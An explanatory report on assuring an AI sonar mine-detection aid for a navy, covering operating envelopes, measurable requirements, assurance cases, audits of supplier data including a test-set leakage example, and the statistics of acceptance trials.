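| Temperature difference, surface to seabed | Under 1 °C | 1–4 °C | 4–8 °C |

Temperature is in the table because layers of warm and cold water bend sound and can hide an object from the sonar. Five factors with three levels each make 243 combinations (3^5), though some may rarely occur. For instance, high waves mix shallow water, so they seldom occur with a large temperature difference. For this reason, EASA allows the range of one factor to depend on another, and expects subject experts to review the ranges and dependencies. Without that review, a supplier could remove a difficult combination by calling it impossible.

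The test data must also fit the envelope, which *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) divides into completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they include every combination of conditions, and representative if those combinations appear in the expected proportions. If 70% of the navy's routes run over sand, a representative set may include almost no rock with dense clutter, where an enemy might well choose to lay mines. A complete set would include such areas, but the average result across it would be a poor estimate of performance on a typical patrol. The paper finds that the literature still has no comprehensive process for achieving both.

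Aviation's rules are still unsettled. Issue 2 of the concept paper is not binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft Issue 3, which covers systems whose human user is remote or absent, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). None of this binds a navy, and conditions at sea differ from those in the air. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) similarly argues that aviation cannot directly apply the guidance for cars. A navy can more readily reuse the method of naming factors, ranges and dependencies than the aviation-specific content.

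### Measures and pass marks

Recall can be measured per picture or per mine. If a mine appears in fifty successive sonar pictures and the aid marks it in five of them, recall is 10% per picture and 100% per mine. The navy cares about mines, so it measures recall per mine. It counts a mine as found if the aid marks it at least once, within 5 metres of its true position and early enough for the operator to act.

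The 60 seconds determine what "early enough" means. At 5 knots, the ship travels 154 metres in a minute. If it then needs 50 metres to stop, the aid must mark the mine at least 204 metres away. Any later mark counts as a miss. At 8 knots the ship would cover 247 metres in the same minute, so the contract also has to state a maximum speed, which the navy sets at 5 knots.

A navy could replace these figures with a demand that the aid work "as well as an experienced operator", but the Department of Defense warns against such comparisons because they don't specify whether the machine must match the best person or the average one, at their peak or on an ordinary day. People's performance also varies a great deal on the tasks that buyers are likely to give to AI. A navy that wants the comparison would have to choose the operators and test them on the same recordings as the aid.

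The navy then decides to require a recall of at least 0.90 at each of the fifteen levels in the table, because an average over all conditions could hide a failure on rock. Proving this separately for each of the 243 combinations would take far too many trials, and the American guidebook says that a test programme must also be feasible. Testing by level needs fewer trials because each one counts towards five levels at once. It could still miss a weakness that appears only when, say, rock and strong temperature layers occur together. The Department of Defense also notes that, without a theory of how the model behaves, testers can't safely assume that the aid will do well between two conditions in which it passed.

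The confidence level is 95%, which here means that an aid whose true recall is below 0.90 would pass at most 5% of such tests. Finding exactly 90 of 100 mines would not be enough, and the acceptance test has to specify how many would be enough.

The navy must fix all of this before anyone sees a result. Otherwise a project team under pressure can find reasons to discard the worst runs or decide that 0.87 was adequate. Some flexibility may be justified. The American guidebook expects programmes to trade a shortfall on one measure against a surplus on another if the mission still succeeds, and an aid with a recall of 0.97 and three false alarms an hour might be a better buy. The navy can allow for that by writing the acceptable trades into the contract in advance.

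### What happens outside the envelope

A ship will eventually take the aid into untested conditions. EASA's concept paper calls for developers to write requirements for monitoring the domain, detecting inputs from outside it and recording data. On the minehunter, instruments can measure depth, waves and temperature directly, but software has to estimate the seabed type and clutter from the sonar picture. These estimates may fail when the picture is unusual, which is when the crew most needs a warning. Tests should therefore include seabeds unlike any in the table, such as a field of coral.

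The requirement must also state what happens after the warning. The navy decides that the aid will grey out its marks and sound a tone, and that the operator will search by eye while the ship slows. Removing the marks altogether would prevent misplaced trust but might hide a correctly marked mine.

### One resilience requirement and one oversight requirement

A poor resilience requirement might read:

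> The aid shall be resilient to changing conditions and to loss of data.

No test could show that an aid had failed this. A better version is:

> When the sonar feed fails or conditions leave the operating envelope, the aid shall warn the operator within 5 seconds in at least 95% of cases. Within 30 seconds after the feed or normal conditions return, it shall again mark mines with a recall of at least 0.90. The navy's test team shall show both with 95% confidence, at ship speeds of up to 5 knots and with interruptions lasting from 1 second to 10 minutes. The head of minehunting trials owns this requirement.

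In 5 seconds the ship moves about 13 metres, which the navy considers tolerable. This requirement covers failures and changed conditions but not deliberate attack, so decoys and tampering need separate requirements.

For oversight, the poor version is familiar from policy documents:

> A human operator shall remain in the loop at all times.

An operator who accepts every mark without looking would satisfy it. EASA likewise says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The better version measures what the operator achieves:

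> In the last hour of a four-hour night watch, trained operators shall have at least 60 seconds to decide about each mark. In that time they shall accept at least 95% of correct marks and reject at least half of the false ones. They shall also report at least half of the mines the aid missed. The navy's test team shall show this with 95% confidence, using operators the supplier did not choose. The officer in charge of operator training owns this requirement.

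The trials are set in the last hour of a night watch because the Department of Defense wants human monitoring to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom. Boredom is a danger with this aid because an operator may see only a few marks in an hour. A second set of trials, with several marks in the same minute, would test monitoring under heavy workload.

The navy can also use these figures to calculate what share of the mines the operator and the aid find together. The aid marks 90% of the mines, and the operator accepts 95% of those marks, which gives 85.5%. The operator also finds half of the 10% that the aid misses, which adds 5%. One survey therefore finds about 90.5% of the mines, barely more than the aid marks by itself. The navy can thus see before signing a contract that a human check would not make the search nearly perfect.

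### The assurance case

Meeting each requirement separately does not yet show that the aid is fit for use. An assurance case connects the results to that conclusion. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is material that establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Part of the sonar aid's case might run:

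- *Claim:* within its operating envelope, the aid finds at least 90% of mines in time for the operator to act.
- *Argument:* the trials covered all fifteen levels, the test mines resemble those an enemy would lay, and the ships used the version of the aid that the navy will buy.
- *Evidence:* trial records, the surveyed positions of the test mines and the version log.
- *Counter-evidence:* the test mines were clean dummies that had been on the seabed for a week, while real mines may have lain there for a year under weed and silt.

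The counter-evidence means the trials no longer support the claim, although the measured recall still stands. The navy can test with older dummies or narrow the claim to recently laid mines.

People who build a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in the system's favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, therefore makes the search for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the case, a documented part of the work. It also describes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. For the sonar aid, someone would try to build the strongest case that it is unsafe, and the project team would have to answer it.

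An assurance case also shows what a supplier assumes but others must guarantee. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera's assurance case depends on body heat showing through the workers' clothes, so the factory may have to restrict what they wear. Similarly, the sonar aid's supplier will assume that the sonar is correctly calibrated, which the sonar's manufacturer or the ship's crew has to guarantee.

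### Preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance

Kapusta and colleagues set out when to do this work. The three phases of their framework support one top-level claim that the system does its job within its stated limits, at an acceptable risk, for as long as it is in service.

In the *prepare* phase, the project team starts an assurance plan and describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, such as a captain in a hurry running the sonar aid at 10 knots. The team identifies the AI components and how people interact with them. It then divides the top-level claim into smaller ones, decides what evidence each needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it, and assigns roles and a schedule. It also plans how to monitor the system once it is in service.

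In the *establish* phase, the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, improves the system and checks that the improvement worked. The team looks for problems in early rounds, perhaps using recorded sonar data, and runs later rounds in realistic conditions. Reviewing the assurance case and accepting it are separate steps, and the system leaves this phase only after the relevant people have accepted the case for the top-level claim.

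The *maintain* phase lasts as long as the system is in service, and its activities have no fixed order. Some run continuously, such as monitoring performance and drift. Others take place on a schedule or after an event, such as an accident, model retraining or the discovery of a new type of mine. Any of them can send the project back to an earlier phase.

The framework sets no pass marks, test methods or roles, so that it can fit many kinds of system. Under it, a system's developers set the criteria that others use to express their confidence in the system. If the developer is an outside supplier, this lets the supplier write the criteria for accepting its own system. The navy can prevent this by setting the pass marks and naming the reviewers in the contract.

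### Whether two auditors would agree

Critics object that an assurance case is too subjective to decide a purchase. When Adler and Klaes presented the method to experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies, one problem discussed was that two auditors may judge the same case differently. One published procedure defines how to assess a case but not when to accept it. Adler and Klaes also cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on techniques that put a number on an auditor's confidence in decisions about critical systems. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that writing a case is also subjective, and that the developer usually reviews it before the certifying authority does.

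Defenders reply that checklists depend on the same judgement but hide it. Whoever wrote the checklist assumed that its items add up to a safe system, and, as Adler and Klaes argue, an auditor who ticks them off never examines that assumption. This is convincing for a new kind of system, where no one yet knows which items matter. For a familiar one, a checklist may well be good enough, and Adler and Klaes grant that it can be faster and cheaper.

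Other replies try to reduce the disagreement. A regulator could require every supplier to prove the same main claims. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates, partly because one team's "robustness claim" may differ greatly from another's. Reviewers can also be more systematic. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outsiders each read the safety case and noted their concerns independently, then checked its logic and searched for counterclaims together. The review took about four person-months. A navy could spend that much time on a mine-detection aid, but not on every piece of office software.

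There is little evidence that any of this makes auditors agree more often. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence through peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing cases with checklists. The interviews don't show whether two practitioners would reach the same verdict.

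Precise requirements narrow what the auditors can disagree about. If the definition of a found mine and the pass mark are fixed, both auditors should agree on whether the aid passed its trials. They may still disagree about whether clean dummies are a fair substitute for mines that have lain on the seabed for a year. The contract should name someone to settle such disagreements and require that person to record the overruled opinion, so that captains who use the aid know about the doubt.

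## Auditing the data, the documents and the supplier's claims

The sonar aid's supplier reports a recall of 0.91, just above the navy's pass mark of 0.90. Sea trials could test that figure, but they are expensive. Auditing the data, documents and software behind it first is cheaper, and if the evidence is unsound, the navy can send the aid back before booking any ships.

The navy's audit has seven steps, and each can fail:

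| Step | What the auditor asks for | When the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each claim, the requirement it supports and the version of the model behind it | The supplier cannot show which version produced its results |
| Access | Datasets, the trained model, training settings and test logs | The supplier withholds something the auditor needs to check a claim |
| Sampling of records | The full history of images that the auditor picks | Records are missing, or contain more errors than the agreed limit |
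| Re-running of results | The supplier's test images and scoring program | The auditor gets a different result, or finds training images in the test |
| Findings | The supplier's factual corrections to a draft | A finding rests on evidence that a second auditor could not check |
| Corrective action | A repair, an explanation of the cause and fresh evidence | The supplier corrects the report but leaves the cause in place |
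| Sign-off | A written decision from a named official | The official leaves a serious finding open and gives no reason |

The navy sets the limits before the audit starts, for the same reason it fixes pass marks before a trial. A purchase can sometimes continue after a failed step. For example, if the supplier refuses to show its training images, the auditor reports the recall figure as unverified. The navy can then reject the bid or rely entirely on its own tests.

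### Scope and timing

The auditor first checks which conditions the supplier's claim covers. The navy requires a recall of 0.90 at each of fifteen levels of depth, seabed and other conditions, so an overall average of 0.91 does not show that the model meets the requirement. The auditor also computes a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash differs from the one in the supplier's test log, the results came from a different version of the model.

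An early audit can be more useful than a thorough one. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for outside assessors and reports first tests of it. It suggests that when resources are short, assurance might be most valuable early. Suppliers have the strongest reason to cooperate while they are still competing for the contract. The navy could briefly audit each bidder's data at that stage, then audit the winner's finished model before the trials.

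### The four kinds of dataset

The US defence department, DoD (2024), distinguishes four kinds of dataset in DoDM 5000.101, its manual for operational testers of AI:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers; testers must also have access |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and choose its settings | Developers; testers through the contract |
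| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Both |
| Independent test | Testers assess how the model will perform in operations | Testers and their trusted agent, never the developers |

Each set protects against a weakness in the one before it. A model may have memorised its training images, so its score on them is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. The supplier therefore uses validation images to compare settings, such as how far each training step shifts the parameters. If the supplier tries 200 settings and keeps the best, part of its score is luck. The test set corrects for that, but the supplier can see it too, and can keep adjusting the model until the test score looks good. The independent test set prevents this because the supplier cannot access it.

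The independent set must share no item with the other three and must represent real operations. DoD wants it to include both inputs like those in training and new kinds, and to allow for faulty ones. For the sonar aid, it might contain images from a rocky channel that the supplier has never surveyed, including some from a damaged sonar. The set may include synthetic data, and testers should enlarge it over time, partly because the supplier learns something about the hidden images from every detailed result they send back. After several rounds of retraining, an unchanged set is no longer truly independent.

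Under the manual, the programme manager sets up a *trusted agent* together with the government's test organisations. The agent helps to build and maintain the test datasets, and works with the testers to identify and hold back data that the developers have not used for training. The agent may need to compare the held-back images with the training images, so the navy should not choose anyone who works for the supplier. Programme managers want their systems to pass, which is a good reason to give the testers a veto over the choice of agent.

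The manual uses "test dataset" loosely. In one paragraph, developers and testers share the test datasets, while in another, testers must withhold them. The second paragraph presumably refers to the independent set, but if a contract copied both, the supplier could argue that it was entitled to see all the test data, so the navy should define the terms itself.

DoD's list of manuals showed no amendment to DoDM 5000.101 as of July 2026, so the original version of 9 December 2024 was still current. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no later manual on testing AI in its entries up to April 2026. DoDM 5000.101 concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, as the sonar aid does, and excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

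Civil agencies also hold back test data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a new evaluation platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### Access rights in the contract

An auditor can examine only what the contract lets them see. DoD tells its test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them:

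- the training and validation datasets
- the model itself, including its architecture and trained parameters
- the training settings
- the developer's computing environment and its system for tracking versions
- the documents on safety, software and mission performance

Testers must have access detailed enough to evaluate the developer's performance results. Programme managers must also secure data rights, since a navy may be able to see images but not be allowed to copy them or pass them to an outside auditor.

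Many American teams could miss these terms. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to hypothetical programmes, including an AI for targeting. It found that the core testing guidance omits some of what a team needs to plan AI tests, and that supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office provides the rest. A team that reads only the core guidance may sign a contract before it learns what its testers need.

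The sonar aid must also run on the navy's own computers during the audit. If it ran only on the supplier's servers, every test would send the supplier the hidden images, which it must not see. This is a real risk because agencies often buy AI as a service, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Suppliers have a fair reason to resist, because their data and training methods may be their main commercial advantage. A supplier could divide its evidence into modules and hide the contents of some, but Adler and Klaes warn that this approach has limits. For instance, if the training images are hidden, nobody outside the company can check whether they also appear in the test. As a compromise, the auditor could run a comparison program on the supplier's premises and take away only the results.

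In October 2025 the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that bought-in systems must meet the same standards and give the same level of assurance as systems developed inside the ministry (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). But according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, the British duties to monitor models and assure them again after changes do not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

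### What the GAO found in 13 acquisitions

The GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions, four of them at the Department of Defense and the rest at three other American agencies. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. The GAO chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common any problem is across government.

Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, described data ownership and intellectual property rights as a challenge. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used AI to assess storm and flood damage from aerial images. Because it had not obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract, it could not share the model's outputs with its federal and state partners.

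Maven, a military programme, uses computer vision to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. It is the closest of the 13 to the brigade's vehicle detector. Its officials held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and afterwards still wanted more training on the clauses. They also said the department had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get it quickly. As a result, they could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries. Later contracts had firmer terms on data and performance.

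All five agencies also found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. NIST officials told the GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not exist, because AI services vary too much. Another FEMA team bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, then found it could not require the supplier to run tests after the award. Maven's officials took a more promising approach, giving several suppliers small contracts and testing their products before making larger commitments. The GAO did not measure whether this led to better systems, but a navy could copy it at modest cost.

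Under US guidance from April 2025, agencies should test AI before they award a contract. Independent evaluations should use data that the supplier cannot access and that closely resemble the data in actual use. Four agencies had no reliable way to learn from each other how to do this. None of them systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, and officials at all four said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

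### Data cards, model cards and the sampling of records

A *data card* explains where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled the data, and what the dataset is for. A *model card* is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, its results under various conditions and how its developers measured those results. DoD requires a programme's test strategy to include both. MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) calls for standard versions, which would let an auditor compare two suppliers' cards line by line.

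A model card is the natural place to record a model's known weaknesses. FEMA staff noticed that the agency's damage-assessment model was poor at telling different types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. According to the GAO, they told the supplier but documented none of this. FEMA then renewed the arrangement for a year, and staff elsewhere in the agency could have used the same contract without knowing about the weaknesses.

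Suppliers usually write the cards themselves, so the auditor treats each entry as a claim to check. Suppose the data card for the sonar aid lists 20,000 training images, all with confirmed labels. The auditor picks 59 of them at random and asks for the complete record of each: the ship, the date, the position, the person who labelled it and the evidence that the object was a mine. If 5% of the records were faulty, the sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty record (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%.

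The supplier must not choose the sample, because it could prepare 59 perfect records. The auditor also takes a second sample from the hardest conditions, such as rock under strong temperature layers, because a random sample may contain few such images. A sonar expert relabels the images in both samples without seeing the original labels.

Checking the images in the dataset cannot reveal images that someone left out, so the auditor also checks that every survey in the ships' logs appears in the dataset. If the logs list twelve surveys and the dataset contains nine, the supplier has to explain the other three. The explanation may be innocent, such as a broken recorder, but if all three surveys took place in rough seas, where the aid performs badly, the reported recall is probably too high.

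### Re-running the supplier's results

The auditor next runs the delivered model on the supplier's test images and scores the outputs with the supplier's program, which should reproduce the recall of 0.91. Then the auditor scores the same outputs with a separate program that applies the contract's definition of a found mine, including its 5-metre limit. If the supplier counted marks within 20 metres of a mine, the first score will match the supplier's report and the second will not.

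Repeating a run without changing anything shows whether the result is stable. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers under eight configurations and over five unchanged repeats. The sonar aid may well give identical marks every time, but the auditor should confirm this before treating a small difference as an error.

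The same researchers read 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. The navy must therefore decide for itself how closely a re-run must match the supplier's report.

The last check is for leaked data, meaning test images that the model has in effect already seen. The supplier used 400 test images, each of a different mine, and the aid found 364 of the mines. The auditor's program compares every test image with all 20,000 training images and ranks the 8 million pairs by similarity, and the auditor inspects the closest ones. In 100 cases the test image nearly duplicates a training image, showing the same mine a second or two later.

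| Test images | Mines | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of training images | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| New images | 300 | 264 | 0.88 |
| All images | 400 | 364 | 0.91 |

The supplier calculated the recall of 0.91 correctly, and that figure passes. On the new images alone, the aid's recall is 0.88, which fails. It misses 12 mines in every 100, a third more than the 9 the supplier reported.

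Engineers can easily cause this by accident. A sonar records many images of a mine as the ship approaches, and the supplier had shuffled all its images before setting some aside for testing, so neighbouring images ended up in both the training and test sets. Assigning whole surveys to either training or testing would have prevented this. A supplier might argue that neighbouring images are different items, so the contract should forbid both exact copies and images of the same mine from appearing in both sets.

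The result has two possible weaknesses. The 100 near-duplicates may have been easy images, perhaps of mines on flat sand, which the aid would have found without any leak. The auditor can check this by comparing the seabeds in the two groups. With only 300 new images, the measured recall is also imprecise, and the true recall could be slightly above 0.90. The audit has shown that the supplier's evidence does not support its claim, but not that the aid cannot meet the requirement.

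### Findings, corrective action and sign-off

According to the GAO, American government auditing standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for an auditor's findings and conclusions. For the sonar aid, the auditor attaches the list of 100 image pairs to the finding so that a second auditor could check them in an afternoon. The auditor also states which rule the supplier broke, what caused the breach and how it affected the recall figure. The supplier may correct factual errors in the draft but cannot edit the conclusions.

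The auditor grades a finding as serious if it could change the navy's decision. A misspelt place name on the data card is minor, but the leak is serious because correcting for it turns a pass into a fail. Deleting the 100 images and reporting 0.88 would correct the figure but not fix the cause of the error. The supplier must also divide its data by survey, collect new test images and let the auditor repeat the similarity search. If the supplier retrains the model, the auditor must examine the new version and re-run the tests.

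At sign-off, the auditor states which claims the evidence supports, and a naval official decides whether the aid may go to trials. These should be different people, because an auditor who also approves the purchase has a reason to understate problems. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence says Responsible AI Senior Officers must make sure that their organisations have escalation routes. These routes matter most when a project team wants to proceed despite a serious finding. The audit report, including any findings against the aid, then goes into the assurance case.

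The official still has to judge how much evidence is enough, and British policy gives limited help. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow systematically read the requirements of JSP 936, the British directive, to identify where teams would struggle to apply them. Their structured interpretive review, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), found eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, evidence management, human-AI interaction, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation for governance but that applying it requires further work on methods, guidance and organisational capabilities.

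A review of this kind can identify gaps in a directive, but only a study of real projects could measure how often projects encounter them and which do the most damage. The finding on adequacy is still credible, since each project sets its own performance targets.

### Who can carry out the audit

The supplier's own quality team can find many of the same faults, and should look for them first, but it is not independent. The navy's project team is independent of the supplier but may be committed to buying the aid. The remaining options are a separate government test organisation, which is more likely to have security clearance and access to classified data, and an outside firm, which may have more experience with machine learning.

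Few people have all the skills these audits require. Adler and Klaes describe people with deep experience in both safety assurance and data science as extremely rare. All five agencies in the GAO's review reported limited access to technical experts, and one team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to set criteria for comparing bids. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) cites shortages of skills and money within government as reasons why security bodies need industry to build their AI. The same shortages make it hard for those bodies to check what industry delivers.

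The market for independent auditors is growing but immature. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation, and considers three ways of assuring the quality of auditors. In June 2026 the trade body techUK said in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that demand was rising in defence and other regulated sectors, but that the profession to deliver assurance credibly did not yet exist. This admission is more persuasive because techUK, which represents technology companies and leads the industry group advising on the roadmap, has an interest in seeing the market grow.

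Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee independence either. Experts who assessed the framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* stressed the value of an ongoing partnership between assessors and developers. Auditors who know a system well will find more faults, but a firm that depends on a supplier for repeat business may hesitate to report them. The navy can reduce this risk by choosing and paying the auditor itself, and by barring the firm from other work for the supplier during the contract. If no suitable firm exists, a government test organisation can lead the audit and bring in specialists for particular tasks, such as searching for near-duplicate images.

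## Acceptance tests of performance: how much testing is enough

Suppose the supplier has divided its data properly, retrained the sonar aid and passed a second audit. The navy can now book ships for the acceptance test, in which the aid must show a recall of at least 0.90. Test crews lay dummy mines at surveyed positions, and a ship sails past them with the aid running. Each mine is one trial, which ends in a detection or a miss. Before the ship leaves port, the navy must decide how many mines to lay and how many misses to allow.

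### From a pass mark to a number of mines

A small test is weak evidence of how well a mine-detection aid performs. An aid with a true recall of only 0.80 still has an 11% chance of finding ten mines out of ten (0.8¹⁰). True recall is the share of mines the aid would find over an endless series of similar trials, so nobody can observe it directly.

To choose the number of mines, the navy imagines a borderline aid with a true recall of exactly 0.90. This aid finds the first mine with probability 0.9, the first two with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and n mines in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. The navy wants the aid to have at most a 5% chance of finding every mine. That chance is 5.2% for 28 mines and 4.7% for 29, and it is even smaller for an aid with a lower recall. So 29 detections in 29 independent trials show, with 95% confidence, that recall is above 0.90.

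The 95% is a property of the test, so an aid that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be good. If every bidder's aid were poor, any that passed would have done so by chance.

The navy can also allow a miss if it lays more mines. A borderline aid can then pass either by finding all n mines or by missing exactly one, which could be any of the n. Its chance of passing is

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

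and first falls below 5% at 46 mines. For two allowed misses, the navy adds the term n(n − 1)/2 × 0.1² × 0.9ⁿ⁻², and needs 61 mines.

### The buyer's risk and the supplier's risk

The table shows how often aids of different quality would pass each test.

| Mines laid | Misses allowed | Passes if true recall is 0.90 | Passes if true recall is 0.95 | Passes if true recall is 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
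| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 60% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% | 72% |
| 180 | 11 | 5% | 81% | 99% |

The *buyer's risk* is the chance of accepting an aid that isn't good enough, and all four tests keep it to 5%. The *supplier's risk* is the chance that a good aid fails, and it varies greatly between the tests. An aid with a true recall of 0.95 comfortably meets the requirement, but it fails the 29-mine test 77% of the time, the 61-mine test 59% of the time and the 180-mine test 19% of the time.

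The supplier's risk also matters to the navy, which could lose a useful aid through bad luck. Good suppliers may not bid if they expect to fail. A short test makes sense mainly when the product is likely to be far better than the requirement. For example, an aid with a recall of 0.99 passes the 29-mine test 75% of the time.

To test the limit of two false alarms an hour, the navy needs enough hours at sea rather than enough mines. An aid that raised false alarms at random, at a true rate of exactly two an hour, would average 20 in ten hours and raise 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The navy can therefore pass an aid that raises at most 12 in ten hours, or 1.2 an hour, as good evidence that its true rate is below two.

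The navy should measure recall and false alarms on the same runs with the same settings. Otherwise the supplier could make the aid more sensitive for one test and less sensitive for the other. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical chemical-attack detector whose developers earn rewards only for the attacks it catches. Training then increases false alarms, possibly until the detector is unusable.

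### No failures in n trials

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. That is roughly 10% after 29 trials and 1% after 300. The rule follows from the chance that a system with failure rate f completes n trials without a failure, which is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is small, this is close to e^(−fn), which is about 5% when fn is 3.

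The rule also shows that testing can't practically prove very low failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 times, the highest failure rate allowed at the strictest level for industrial machinery, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. At 20 mines a day, that would take the navy more than four years.

Different formulas give slightly different limits on the failure rate. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied AI models that answer questions about images. Two people checked whether 300 altered questions had kept their meaning, and all 300 had. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but the published limit is 1.3% because its formula splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of a range. A contract should therefore name the formula as well as the confidence level.

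### Many images of one mine

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result for one mine doesn't help predict the result for another. Fifty successive sonar images of the same mine are far from independent. They show it on the same patch of seabed from nearly the same angle, so an aid that misses it in the first image will probably miss it in the second. A supplier that reports 1,450 detections in 1,450 images may have tested its aid on only 29 mines.

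Repeated passes over a mine on different days are somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials they are worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the total number of passes, m is the number of passes over each mine, and r is the correlation between passes over the same mine. Suppose the ship passes each of 20 mines ten times, which makes 200 passes. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 36 independent trials. The navy can avoid having to estimate r by counting each mine once.

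Large test sets can also contain exact repeats. In Wan and Wang's study, the 661,500 entries for each model included only 384,069 distinct inputs, because some alterations changed nothing. They counted each distinct input once when they measured coverage.

### A pass mark for every condition

The navy requires a recall of 0.90 at each of fifteen levels, such as rocky seabed. There are five conditions with three levels each, so every mine counts towards five levels, and 87 well-placed mines can provide 29 for every level. Testing all 243 combinations separately, with 29 mines each, would take 7,047 mines.

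Even the smaller plan would reject almost every good aid. It allows no misses at any level, so an aid must find all 87 mines to pass, and one with a true recall of 0.95 at every level would do so about 1% of the time. With 61 mines and two allowed misses per level, the same aid would still pass less than 7% of the time, because it must pass at every level.

The navy doesn't need a higher confidence level to compensate for running fifteen tests. An aid that is weak on rock must pass the rock test to be accepted, and its chance of passing is still at most 5%. The extra tests only increase the supplier's risk of having a good aid rejected.

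The navy could lay several hundred more mines, or it could relax the requirement for each level before the trials begin. For example, it might demand a recall of 0.90 overall and at least 0.80 at each level. With 61 mines at a level, an aid could miss six and still show with 95% confidence that its recall there is at least 0.80. An aid with a true recall of 0.95 would pass at any given level about 97% of the time. Relaxing the requirement is more practical, but the navy would have to accept that the aid may miss up to one mine in five on its worst seabed. Whether it can accept that depends on how well the operators and the second survey find the mines that the aid misses.

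### Covering the combinations

The navy still has to decide which levels to combine in each run. *Combinatorial testing* aims to cover many combinations with few runs. Its simplest form, *pairwise testing*, includes every pair of levels from different factors in at least one run.

Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of levels, which makes 90 pairs of levels to cover. One run covers ten of them at once. Nine runs would be enough if no pair ever appeared twice, but no such design exists for five factors with three levels each. The smallest design has eleven runs:

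| Run | Seabed | Depth | Mine-sized objects | Waves | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mud | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Mud | Middle | Middle | High | Middle |
| 3 | Sand | Low | Middle | Middle | High |
| 4 | Rock | Middle | Low | Middle | Middle |
| 5 | Sand | High | Middle | Low | Middle |
| 6 | Sand | Middle | High | Middle | Low |
| 7 | Mud | High | High | Middle | High |
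| 8 | Rock | Low | High | High | Middle |
| 9 | Sand | High | Low | High | High |
| 10 | Rock | Middle | High | Low | High |
| 11 | Rock | High | Middle | High | Low |

Run 10 combines rock with a large temperature difference, a pair that a test by level might never include. Every level appears in at least three runs, so 21 mines per run give at least 63 for every level and 231 in total. The crew can choose the seabed, depth and clutter by choosing the site, but may have to wait weeks for the right waves and temperature. Mines in the same run also share weather, so their results aren't fully independent, though spreading each run over several days would help.

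The design has no run that combines rock, deep water and many mine-sized objects. The factors have 270 possible three-way combinations of levels, and eleven runs can cover at most 110 of them. Covering all 270 takes 33 runs.

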